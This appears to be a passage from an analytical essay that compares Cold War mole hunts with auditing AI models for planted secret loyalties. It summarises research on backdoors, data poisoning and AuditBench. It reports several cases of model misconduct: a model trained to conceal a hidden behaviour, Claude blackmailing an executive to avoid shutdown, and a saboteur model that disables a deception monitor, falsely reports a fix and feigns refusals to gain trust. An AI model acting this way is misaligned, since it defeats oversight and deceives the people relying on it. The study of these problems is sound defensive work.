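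The timing of Ames's deposits was much stronger evidence than his wealth. A rich family, or even emerald smuggling, could have explained the money, but not why he deposited it just after lunches with a Soviet official. The FBI knew of at least 14 meetings over about 14 months. Suppose investigators count the day of each meeting and the two days after it, which covers 42 of roughly 420 days, or one in ten. Suppose they also find five deposits, all made on those days. If the deposits were unrelated to the meetings, the chance of this would be one in 100,000. Even after checking 198 people, an investigator would be unlikely to find such a match by accident. However, Ames split large payments into several smaller deposits, so an investigator would have to count each group as one deposit.

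Accounts differ on how the FBI came to focus on Ames. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says that the joint unit was relatively certain about Ames by October 1992, and that the unit's March 1993 report led the FBI to open an intensive investigation. But that report only included him in a list of about 40 people with access. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* reports, partly from the inspector general's classified findings, that in the spring of 1993 a former Russian intelligence officer gave the FBI a description that did not name Ames but was so specific that he became the focus within days. The FBI used it to get permission to examine his records and later to monitor his telephone and computer.

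The two accounts are compatible if the money made Ames the leading suspect and the informant gave the FBI grounds for surveillance. It is harder to judge how much credit each deserves, because the officials spoke to the newspaper during an argument over whether the FBI should take charge of such cases. Neither kind of evidence proved that Ames was a spy. On 15 September 1993 the FBI searched his rubbish and found a torn note in his handwriting about a secret meeting in Bogotá. FBI and CIA officials told the CIA Inspector General that they were not certain until then. The FBI arrested Ames on 21 February 1994.

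### Robert Hanssen, 1979 to 2001

Robert Hanssen was an FBI officer who spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) describes three periods of spying:

| Period | Whom he spied for | Payment | Why he stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–81 | Soviet military intelligence | At least $21,000 | His wife found him with a message from it |
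| 1985–91 | The KGB | At least $500,000 and three diamonds | He blamed guilt, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew of a new mole hunt |
| 1999–2001 | The KGB's successor | $50,000 in August 1999, and later payments left for him | The FBI arrested him |

These gaps made him harder to find, because investigators looking for a pattern in recent losses would find nothing during the years he was inactive.

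Ames's spying also helped to hide Hanssen's. In October 1985 Hanssen named two KGB officers who were working for the FBI, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Ames had already named both in June. Once the FBI had caught Ames, his betrayal seemed to explain their deaths, which no longer pointed to anyone else.

The FBI had looked into those two losses in 1986. A six-person task force found that the FBI's document controls were too poor to establish which employees had known about the two men, and it therefore investigated none of them. In September 1987 it reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although it had not discovered how the KGB had caught the men. This finding meant little because the records that might have contained such evidence did not exist.

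### The wrong suspect

After Ames's arrest some losses remained unexplained, and the FBI began looking for another mole. It decided early that the mole worked at the CIA and settled on an officer there, Brian Kelley. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, whose report does not name Kelley, found that the FBI had information suggesting the mole might be one of its own employees. Yet the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of them. Its investigators treated the chance of an FBI mole as practically zero, so they did not consider whether one could explain the evidence they had against Kelley.

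Some senior FBI managers had serious doubts about Kelley's guilt but deferred to the investigators. The FBI sent the Justice Department a report that appeared to seek his prosecution but left out important weaknesses in the case, so the department's lawyers could not check the FBI's reasoning as they were supposed to. Kelley was innocent, and the CIA kept him away from his work for more than a year.

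The FBI had missed a lead to Hanssen in 1993. That July he approached a Russian military intelligence officer in the garage of the man's apartment building. Hanssen said that he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as "Ramon Garcia", and offered him a package about double agents, which the officer refused. The Russians apparently took Hanssen, a genuine volunteer, for an American provocation and protested to the US government. The FBI learned from the protest that someone claiming to be one of its own people had confessed to spying, but it failed to identify him, and Hanssen followed the investigation on the FBI's computers.

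The case against Kelley collapsed in late 2000, when the FBI bought material about the mole from a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly for about $7 million. The material included a recording of the mole on the telephone, and FBI officers recognised Hanssen's voice. This evidence could clear Kelley as well as identify Hanssen, because it did not depend on anyone's theory about where the mole worked.

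The FBI still had to catch Hanssen spying. It offered him a post at headquarters, where it could watch him, and he started work there in January 2001. On 12 February it found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a dead drop. It arrested him six days later, after he had left a package at another dead drop.

### What the routine checks missed

The CIA and FBI had several routine ways to notice a traitor. They often failed because nobody carried out the check or acted on what it found:

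| Check | Ames | Hanssen |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | He passed in 1986 and 1991 | The FBI never asked him to take one |
| Background reinvestigation | In 1991 it recorded his unexplained spending, but a reviewer saw no sign of espionage | He had one in 25 years |
| Financial checks | Cash transactions appeared in Treasury records, but the inquiry stalled | He never had to disclose his finances, and banked KGB money in his own name near FBI headquarters |
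| Reports from people who knew him | A colleague's report in 1989 started the financial inquiry | In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI officer, reported unexplained cash, but a supervisor dismissed it |
| Computer records | His last office let him copy secret files onto disks | The system recorded his searches, but nobody reviewed them |
| Control of documents | The CIA had stopped searching bags at the exit | He removed hundreds of classified documents unnoticed |

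The reports from a colleague and a brother-in-law, who each knew what the suspect could normally afford, were the most useful of these. The FBI had no set procedure for passing on such reports and no central office to collect them. If it had had them, someone could have compared the brother-in-law's story with Hanssen's access to the lost cases.

Other warning signs were too common to be much help. Ames drank heavily, slept at his desk and submitted his accounts late, but so did some loyal officers. Hanssen went to Mass every day, was strongly anti-communist and had no drinking or gambling problem. His mishandling of secrets was a better sign. In the early 1990s he broke into colleagues' computers, then reported this to his managers as a demonstration of poor security, and they believed him.

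### A traitor who knows the checks

Ames had headed counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations, where he reviewed whether agents were genuine and whether the KGB had discovered them. He knew which agents were best placed to tell the CIA about him. According to Burkett, a KGB officer persuaded him to name them, but Ames said nobody had prompted him and he did it partly to protect himself. If Ames's account is true, the losses that eventually led investigators to him began partly as an attempt to avoid another kind of check, exposure by a source inside the KGB.

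He also prepared innocent explanations. His meetings with Chuvakhin were part of his job. He kept most cash deposits under $10,000, the amount at which banks had to report them. He also had a notarised letter drawn up describing the money for his house as a gift from his mother-in-law. He told investigators he had expected someone to ask about the house, but nobody did.

Hanssen protected himself against the KGB as well as the FBI. He refused to tell his handlers his name, so that a Russian source could not give it to the Americans. He searched the FBI's computers for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. In the spring of 1999 he found the file on the hunt for him and learned that the investigators suspected a CIA officer. He later told the inspector general's staff that he had wanted to warn the Russians and save the innocent man. The discovery, together with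 his debts, led him to start spying again.

Even so, neither man was especially careful. Ames kept notes to the KGB on his home computer and lent a laptop full of secret files to his boss, who wanted to play games on it. Hanssen once used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB. Their knowledge helped them mainly because they knew which rules nobody enforced. A check can also deter someone from starting to spy. Ames said he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year.

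### Limiting the damage before anyone is caught

Mole hunts can take years, so a service also needs to limit what an undiscovered mole can betray. The most direct way is compartmentation, which means giving employees access only to the secrets their work requires. Suppose a division has 200 officers and runs 20 agents. If everyone can read every file, one mole can betray all 20. If only 15 officers know about each agent, a typical mole will know about one or two. When an agent disappears, investigators also start with 15 suspects instead of 200.

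In January 1986 the CIA's Soviet division sharply restricted who knew about its new cases. Some of the agents in those cases seemed to survive while Ames was still spying, which suggests the restrictions helped.

Even with compartmentation, somebody has to be able to compare cases, and that person can do enormous harm if he is the mole, as Ames did. The CIA Inspector General also blamed excessive compartmentation for poor communication between the CIA's counterintelligence and security offices during the hunt for Ames. The restrictions also have to apply in practice. In New York, Hanssen could sit for hours in a closed file room reading about Soviet sources whose cases had nothing to do with his job. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reports that Justice Department auditors found the FBI had improved the security of its systems since his arrest but had not finished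 the work.

A service can also require two people for especially sensitive acts, such as copying many files or meeting an opposing service's officials. Ames met Chuvakhin alone at least 14 times. If a colleague had gone with him, Ames would have needed another way to deliver documents and collect his money. But the rule takes more staff and cannot stop an officer from passing on what he remembers.

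Periodic reinvestigation limits how long a mole can last, but it does little to prevent damage in the first few months. Under the CIA's five-year cycle, someone who began spying at a random time would wait two and a half years on average for the next check. Ames betrayed his most important agents, and Hanssen named Motorin and Martynov, within two months of first approaching the KGB. The CIA was also behind schedule, and Ames had gone almost ten years without a polygraph before his 1986 test.

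The United States has since replaced most periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking criminal, financial and other records of people with security clearances. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled everyone it had cleared, about 3.6 million people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly criticised delays and unreliable cost estimates for the supporting computer system, which the department had planned to finish in 2019. Those criticisms concern how the government built the system, not whether continuous vetting finds spies sooner. To judge that, an evaluation would have to compare the real cases the vetting caught with those it missed, and count the hours spent on false alarms. If the vetting flagged 1 percent of the 3.6 million in a year, investigators would have 36,000 cases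 to look into.

Continuous vetting might have drawn attention to Ames in 1985, when his first large cash deposit entered the Treasury's records. But the CIA had that record by January 1990 and took more than two years to follow it up. Hanssen would have been harder to catch this way. His savings account might have exposed him, but he also hid cash, sometimes $100,000, in a gym bag at home, where no bank record would show it.

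## Where the comparison with AI systems holds and where it fails

Some organisations now give AI models the kind of access that Ames and Hanssen had. A model may read an agency's files, write its software or draft its reports, and the people who rely on it usually can't see why it gave a particular answer. If somebody has trained the model to favour an outside party, its users face a problem like that of a case officer whose agent secretly works for someone else. But nobody has to persuade a model to betray anyone, and whoever holds the model's files can copy it, so some of the older methods carry over better than others.

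### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposed a research programme on this problem. According to their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors, users or others it affects. That actor, which they call the principal, could be a government, a company or an executive of the firm that built the model.

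Suppose the navy uses a model to compare suppliers' bids for parts of its new submarine, and the model recommends a bid that is not the best. There are four possible reasons:

- It misread a price. This is an error, and over many bids such errors should not keep helping the same supplier.
- The navy has published an instruction to prefer domestic suppliers. This is an openly disclosed bias.
- The text it learned from praised one supplier, and it picked up a preference that nobody intended. This is an accident of training.
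- A supplier bribed an employee of the AI company to train the model in its favour. This is a secret loyalty.

The recommendation could be the same in all four cases, so investigators also need to know how the preference got there.

Companies sometimes advertise a bias. Miller (2026) reported in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that Elon Musk and xAI presented a new version of Grok as the least "politically correct" model available. Customers can decide whether they want an advertised bias. Kwon and colleagues think public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be able to deal with open loyalties, but a secret loyalty is designed to escape all three.

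Accidental preferences are common, and they are harder to tell apart from planted ones. In one test in *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a prompt that mentioned either their own maker or another company, then estimated the chance that an AI investment bubble would burst. In this and a second test, Anthropic's Claude models favoured Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT models were neutral, and Google's Gemini models leaned against Google, a result the company is unlikely to have wanted.

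In an even clearer case, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models told they were "Kingo", a fictitious model, strongly preferred Ramp AI, the fictitious company that had supposedly trained them. Nobody could have planted a loyalty to a company that does not exist, so a model can evidently favour its maker just because of what it has been told about itself.

### How widely a loyalty acts, and how freely

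Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty takes effect. At one end, the model acts only on a trigger, such as a code word. At the other, it looks for an opportunity in every conversation. Action breadth is how much the model decides for itself once the loyalty is active. These invented examples show the extremes:

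| | The planter has fixed the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only on a trigger | Adds one particular flaw to software when it sees a code word | On seeing the code word, looks for any way to help the principal |
| Judges every situation | Recommends the principal's products whenever someone is buying | Helps the principal whenever this seems useful and safe |

Researchers call the top left case a backdoor and have studied it for years. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* explains what changes towards the bottom right. Someone planting a broad loyalty gives the model a goal, rather than specifying what it will do as they would with a backdoor. The model then has to identify the principal and his aims, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting would expose it. The difference resembles that between a saboteur ordered to wreck one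 pump and Kim Philby, who used his own judgment on Moscow's behalf for decades.

A backdoor triggered by a code word is hard to find because testers are unlikely to guess the word. Investigators have more chances to notice a pattern when a model has a broad loyalty that needs no code word, although each act may look like ordinary advice. Only so many governments, companies and powerful individuals could plausibly have planted a loyalty in a particular model, so an auditor can also test for loyalty to each in turn.

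Researchers have built narrow secret loyalties into models for study, but it is not yet known whether current methods can produce broad ones. One reader of the essay on backdoors argued that this would be easy, since a large model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave. The essayist agreed that the model has this knowledge, but replied that giving it a lasting disposition to act on it would still be harder than training it to take an action when it sees a trigger. Only experiments can settle the disagreement. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for a principal, but might gain them in the near future.

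### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known case in a model in public use began in July 2025. Within days of xAI releasing Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Musk, xAI's owner, before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). He asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. It searched Musk's posts on his social network, X, and answered "Israel". In another user's test, 54 of the 64 citations in one answer referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

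The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango. Kwon and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate how undisclosed behaviour tied to one person can look in a deployed model. The episode does not demonstrate a secret loyalty, because the evidence for each part of the definition is weak.

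There is no evidence that anyone planted the behaviour. Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and therefore looked for Musk's views when asked for its own. xAI gave the same explanation on 15 July. The company had an interest in calling the behaviour unintended, but the tests are consistent with its explanation. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, the model searched widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides. When another user asked for Grok's own view, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

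Grok 4 also did not hide its searches. Users could read them on their screens, and Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of the model's displayed reasoning about "alignment with Elon Musk's view". But xAI had not disclosed the behaviour in advance and had published no system card, the technical document in which developers usually describe a model's training and tests. The definition of a secret loyalty in the abstract of Kwon and colleagues' paper does not mention intention, and Grok 4 comes closer to meeting that version.

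Finally, repeating Musk's opinions does not necessarily advance his interests, and in this case it embarrassed his company. Other tests of Grok do not show that it generally favours him. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test by a company that sells LLM testing tools, found Grok harsher on Musk's companies than any other model it tried. A Washington Post test, summarised in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, found that Grok used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Neither result rules out a loyalty to Musk limited to a few subjects.

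xAI added an instruction that answers should come from the model's own analysis and not from the beliefs of Musk or xAI. It also said it was working on a fix to the model itself, which was sensible, since an instruction can suppress a tendency without removing it. To show that somebody had planted a loyalty, an investigator would need something like training records in which xAI staff had rewarded deference to Musk.

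### Five parts of the comparison

| Human case | Closest counterpart in an AI model | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Training that instils the loyalty | Weakly. A recruit needs a reason to agree, and a model does not |
| Turning an agent who has already passed his tests | Tampering with a model that has already passed its checks | Mostly, but a developer can detect an altered file |
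| Side communications | Undisclosed channels to the principal or to other AI systems | Partly. A model may serve its principal without any contact |
| Feed material | Good behaviour under test | Yes, and it usually costs the principal even less |
| Reinvestigation | Repeated audits | Yes, but for a different reason |

A case officer learns about a recruit's motives while cultivating him, but training an AI model has no such stage. Banerjee and Aarne expect most attackers to tamper with training data, either the public text that a model learns from first or the mostly private material that the company uses later, which normally only an insider can alter. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned a weakness from it that let users get round its safety rules. This backdoor did not serve any particular person or group.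 Such tampering can leave evidence in stored data and access logs, whereas a recruiter's conversation at a trade fair may leave none.

Turning an agent has a closer counterpart in AI, because a company can change a model's behaviour after release. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July 2025 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. Fortune (2025) reported that users noticed a shift after xAI changed the system prompt. xAI made these changes to its own model, but an intruder with the same access could make others.

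A service can't tell by looking at an agent whether the other side turned him on his last trip. But a developer can record a checksum of a model's file, which is a short digital fingerprint, and compare it later to see whether the file has changed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing such records at every stage of development. This would expose a swapped file, but not a loyalty planted before the first signature.

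The translator in the CIA's double-agent case needed secret writing because the KGB wanted information from him and had to send him instructions. A model trained to favour one supplier doesn't need to report to anyone or receive instructions, so the absence of a hidden channel is weaker evidence of loyalty in a model than in a human agent. Models do sometimes use undisclosed channels. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes tests in which OpenAI's models communicated with one another through message boards they had no permission to use, but the article mentions no outside principal.

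Good behaviour is even weaker evidence of a model's loyalty than true reports are of an agent's. The home service had to decide whether it could risk releasing a real drawing of the submarine. A supplier whose model is secretly loyal to it loses nothing when the model translates a letter well for the navy, so it can let the model do honest work for years. The useful tests are those in which honesty would hurt the secret principal, as Zhomov's escape would have hurt the KGB. But if the model is judging a contract that the auditors invented, honesty wouldn't hurt the supplier, so the test works only if the model believes the contract is real.

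Services reinvestigate people because people acquire debts, grievances and new friends. A stored model doesn't change by itself, so repeating the same test a year later adds little. An audit is worth repeating when the developer updates the model, when the operator gives it new instructions or access, or when someone has invented a better test. Auditors can also apply the better test to old versions of the model, whereas a service can't test an agent as he was five years ago.

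### What copying changes

The CIA could not make GTPROLOGUE forget a question and then ask it again with one word changed. Auditors can do this with a model as often as they like. Suppose they give it 1,000 pairs of evenly matched bids, with one bid in each pair under the suspected principal's name, and then the same pairs with an invented name in its place. If the model picks that bid 600 times in the first set and 500 times in the second, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Ten decisions by a human official would be too few to reveal so small a preference. But more trials don't help if the model's loyalty depends on a code word that none of the bids contains. Researchers can also examine, within limits, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour.

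Copying also makes agreement weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would endorse a rigged bid. If the navy asks five unrelated models with that same risk, the chance that all five endorse it is 1 in 100,000. If it asks five copies of one model, and the risk comes from a planted loyalty they would all share, the chance is still 10 percent. SOE similarly mistook agreement for confirmation when it heard the same story over several Dutch radios that were all in German hands. Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence, although those models may have learned from the same poisoned text. The research agenda advises governments to buy from several suppliers and to get their testing tools from someone other than the maker of the system they are testing.

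The damage also multiplies, because a loyalty in a popular model is present wherever people use it, while Hanssen could work in only one office at a time. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that adds subtle flaws to American software for nine months before anyone notices, after which nobody knows which recent programs to trust. On the other hand, investigators who find the loyalty in one copy have found it in all of them.

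A model has no debts, salary or resentment about promotion, and nothing that corresponds to Ames's bank deposits, so its operators can learn nothing from a study of motives or finances. Those checks are still useful when applied to the people who train it. Much of what services have learned about searching for a mole therefore applies more directly to the AI company's staff than to the model.

### Deterring the person who plants a loyalty

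A planted loyalty differs from an accidental one because somebody chose to create it, and that person may fear punishment. Suppose an employee expects to gain 10 units if his tampering succeeds and to lose 40 if he is caught. Tampering stops being worthwhile for him once the chance of being caught exceeds 20 percent. If a chief executive expected to gain 1,000 from controlling a very powerful model, with the same loss if caught, the chance would have to exceed 96 percent to deter him or her.

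Banerjee and Aarne consider who might try, and what each would risk:

- States, which they think most likely to attempt it, risk diplomatic damage and retaliation.
- Employees risk prosecution and civil claims. American law on economic espionage clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, nobody has tested the computer fraud law against an employee who tampered with a model using access he was allowed to have.
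- Terrorist groups risk retaliation or prosecution, but probably have the skill only for crude attempts.
- An AI system with goals of its own might tamper with the training of its successor. None of these penalties would deter it.

Executives need separate attention because they can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the internal review of their own conduct. Kwon and colleagues want restrictions on access to training systems to apply to executives too.

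Deterrence also requires investigators to trace the loyalty to the person who planted it, and finding it in the model may not be enough to do that. Models pick up preferences by accident, so a guilty employee could claim that the loyalty was accidental too. Tamper-proof records of who changed the training data would make that defence much harder to sustain. They can also protect an innocent employee from the kind of suspicion that fell on Brian Kelley.

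### Counterintelligence officers for AI systems

Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, an American military college, argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026) that agencies should apply counterintelligence to the AI models they use. Graves cites the CIA's plans for AI as one reason. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years AI "co-workers" would help its analysts draft key judgments. A model in that role selects which reports an analyst sees first and which it leaves out, so it could distort a conclusion without stealing anything.

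Graves would put an AI counterintelligence officer inside each agency, independent of the company that supplies the model. The officer would have a security clearance, a counterintelligence background and enough technical knowledge to understand an audit. The job would include tracking which data each AI agent had used and which reports it had helped to write. The officer would also check whether the agents behaved differently when the stakes were high and whether their stated reasons matched what inspection tools showed. Each model would be rechecked periodically to account for new threats and changes in its training.

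If a model turned out to be unreliable, the officer would work out which reports it had influenced and which decisions had relied on those reports. The supplier can correct its model, but it isn't allowed to read the intelligence estimates that the model influenced, so it can't withdraw them.

One objection is that human categories mislead when people apply them to models. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Graves and calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by staff. The comparison is fair for access and harm, since official definitions of insider risk already include people who do damage unwittingly. But in the experiment with Kingo, a few words in a prompt reversed the models' preferences between companies, whereas an officer's allegiance does not change with the name on his badge.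 An investigator who expected a model to have one settled allegiance could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for a planted loyalty. He might also open a file on each AI agent as if it were an employee, even though a thousand of them could be copies of one model.

In Graves's main example, from 2025, Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a fictional company's email, and Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from shutting it down. Most of the 16 models Anthropic tested showed some tendency to blackmail in similar situations. These results are a good reason to watch what a model does with its access, but Claude was not serving an outside party. According to Graves, Anthropic's latest explanation is that Claude had absorbed stories about machines that resist being switched off.

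Graves anticipates much of the objection. She accepts that models are not spies and do not act from greed or ideology, and that an agency can pause, copy and partly inspect them. Most of the work she describes doesn't depend on a human motive. An agency needs to know which reports a model influenced, whether the problem came from a planted loyalty, an accident or an error. It also needs to warn readers, which the CIA failed to do for 95 reports from agents it knew or suspected to be controlled. Her idea of periodic reinvestigation needs more adjustment, because a change to the model or its instructions is a better reason for a new check than the passage of time.

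It is less clear that the job needs a counterintelligence officer. Someone with that training may be better at asking who would gain from a distorted report, but Angleton's career shows that the same training can lead a person to see hostile plans in coincidences. Graves reports no trial of her proposal. An agency could run one by planting a bias in a test model, giving the model's records to a counterintelligence officer and to an ordinary testing team, and comparing their findings. The trial should also include models with no planted bias, to measure how often the officer and the team raise false alarms.

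## What audits of AI models for hidden loyalties have found

Researchers already run trials much like the one that would test Graves's proposal. One group gives an AI model a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. A search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model is called an alignment audit. The first group knows the right answer, so it can score the auditors. An intelligence service can rarely check its judgements about real agents this way. The hidden behaviour can be a secret loyalty, but most trials so far have used other behaviours.

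### How auditors look for a hidden behaviour

Auditors can question the model, examine its training data or read its internal activity.

Auditors can question a model by posing as different people, setting it tasks and comparing thousands of answers, as well as asking it whom it serves. Anyone who can use the model can do this, but it only reveals behaviour that the questions bring out. If the navy's model favours one supplier when it compares bids, auditors who ask it only about history and cookery will miss the bias.

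Training data can reveal a planted behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The auditor might notice thousands of suspicious documents praising the supplier, for example. But developers usually keep much of this data private, and there is far too much of it for people to read.

A model's internal activity consists of the long lists of numbers, called activations, that it computes between reading a text and producing its answer. Auditors who have the model's files can record the activations and search them for things the model has not written, but they need another tool to interpret them, and that tool can be wrong.

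The first trials used human auditors. In one from 2025, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. In another that year, questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. People who have learned the answer can't repeat a trial, so researchers have started using AI systems as auditors.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or opposing the regulation of AI. One is a geopolitical loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. In another, which resembles a loyalty, the model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

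The researchers also trained the models not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, before this training, models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations confessed in about 9 percent of trials, while those that had learned it from documents describing the behaviour confessed in about 51 percent. The more effective of two training methods reduced these rates to about 1 and 2 percent. The researchers later found an error in that method's data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rates below come from the corrected models.

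The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In every investigation it could hold ordinary conversations with the model being audited, and in most it also had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

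Three of the tools were unusual ways of questioning:

- Text completion: the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant.
- User sampling: the model writes what a user might say.
- Prefilling: the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model has to continue from there.

The auditor could use these by itself or with help from a second AI model, which wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Other tools read or altered the audited model's internal activity. Petri, an automated testing program, supplied summaries of conversations it had already held with the audited model.

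| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

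Ordinary conversation was enough to find behaviours such as flattery, which appear in almost every answer, but it often failed to bring out the loyalty to Russia.

User sampling with a helper was especially good at finding the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. The model had learned from conversations with them, so when it had to write a user's message, it sometimes wrote as somebody who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated users from different companies. Against models with the weaker training not to confess, the auditor found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts when the model had learned it one way and 14 of 16 when it had learned it the other way. This is encouraging for the search for secret loyalties, because the auditor didn't know in advance whom the model favoured.

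Tools that read a model's internal activity sometimes helped too. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the auditor succeeded once in 16 attempts with conversation alone and 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into parts with labels such as "AI governance". But the auditor succeeded 15 times using text completion with a helper, without access to the model's internal activity.

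A model's training affected the auditor's success as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate was highest, at 51.3 percent, against models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training not to confess. It was 22.2 percent against models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Nine of the 12 extra tools lowered the auditor's success rate against this second group, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion with a helper found more than 80 percent of the behaviours that models had learned from documents, whether they had the weaker or the stronger training not to confess.

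Someone planting a real loyalty would choose the training method, and the auditor probably wouldn't know which method they chose. The overall figure of 58 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often an audit would find a real secret loyalty. The researchers also used the loyalty to Russia, along with five other behaviours, while developing their tools, so the tools may do worse on a loyalty that wasn't used in their development.

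AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because all its models have a planted behaviour. An auditor that had to make ten guesses about an ordinary model would get all ten wrong. If planted loyalties are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections, as they can when a service polygraphs all its staff to find a few spies.

The test could overstate how easy hidden loyalties are to detect, because training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that make that behaviour easier to find than a more diffuse one. It could also understate what audits can achieve, because the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available, and a better one might use the same tools more successfully.

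### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

The researchers also scored most of the tools without the auditor, by running each one on a fixed set of prompts and checking whether its output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not help the auditor. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and found three reasons for it.

The auditor never used text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the investigations where it could have. Without a helper, the auditor succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on the behaviours that text completion reliably revealed with a helper.

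Some tools also distracted the auditor. With Petri's summaries, it recognised models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with conversation alone. But it recognised models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and asked about a third as many questions of its own. The tool that pushed models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these.

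Finally, the auditor could see relevant evidence and misunderstand it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

A developer that chooses auditing tools by what an expert can find with them may therefore overestimate how well its audits work. It needs to test the tool and the auditor together.

### Anthropic's test with three saboteurs

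In January 2026 Anthropic tested the audit it carries out before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, for which the company prepared five versions of a Claude model. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. One saboteur did as much damage as it could, and the other two were usually less destructive. The researchers had not trained any of the three to evade an audit.

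Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all of them correctly, putting the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for each of the two benign models.

In one conversation, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a crashing program that watched other AI models for signs of deception. The model disabled the program's checks and reported that it had fixed the problem. In another, someone demanded that the model release an AI system without permission. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later.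 It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour, although the reasoning described the same strategy as Begoum's build-up material.

The automated auditor alone would have caught only the most destructive of the three models. It nearly always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but it left this out of its overall reports on the other two models, whose average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. As with the Defense Intelligence Agency's fabrication notice, the warning existed but did not reach the report people would read.

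The benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells, which made the test harder. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded by itself if the comparison had been with one of the commercial models.

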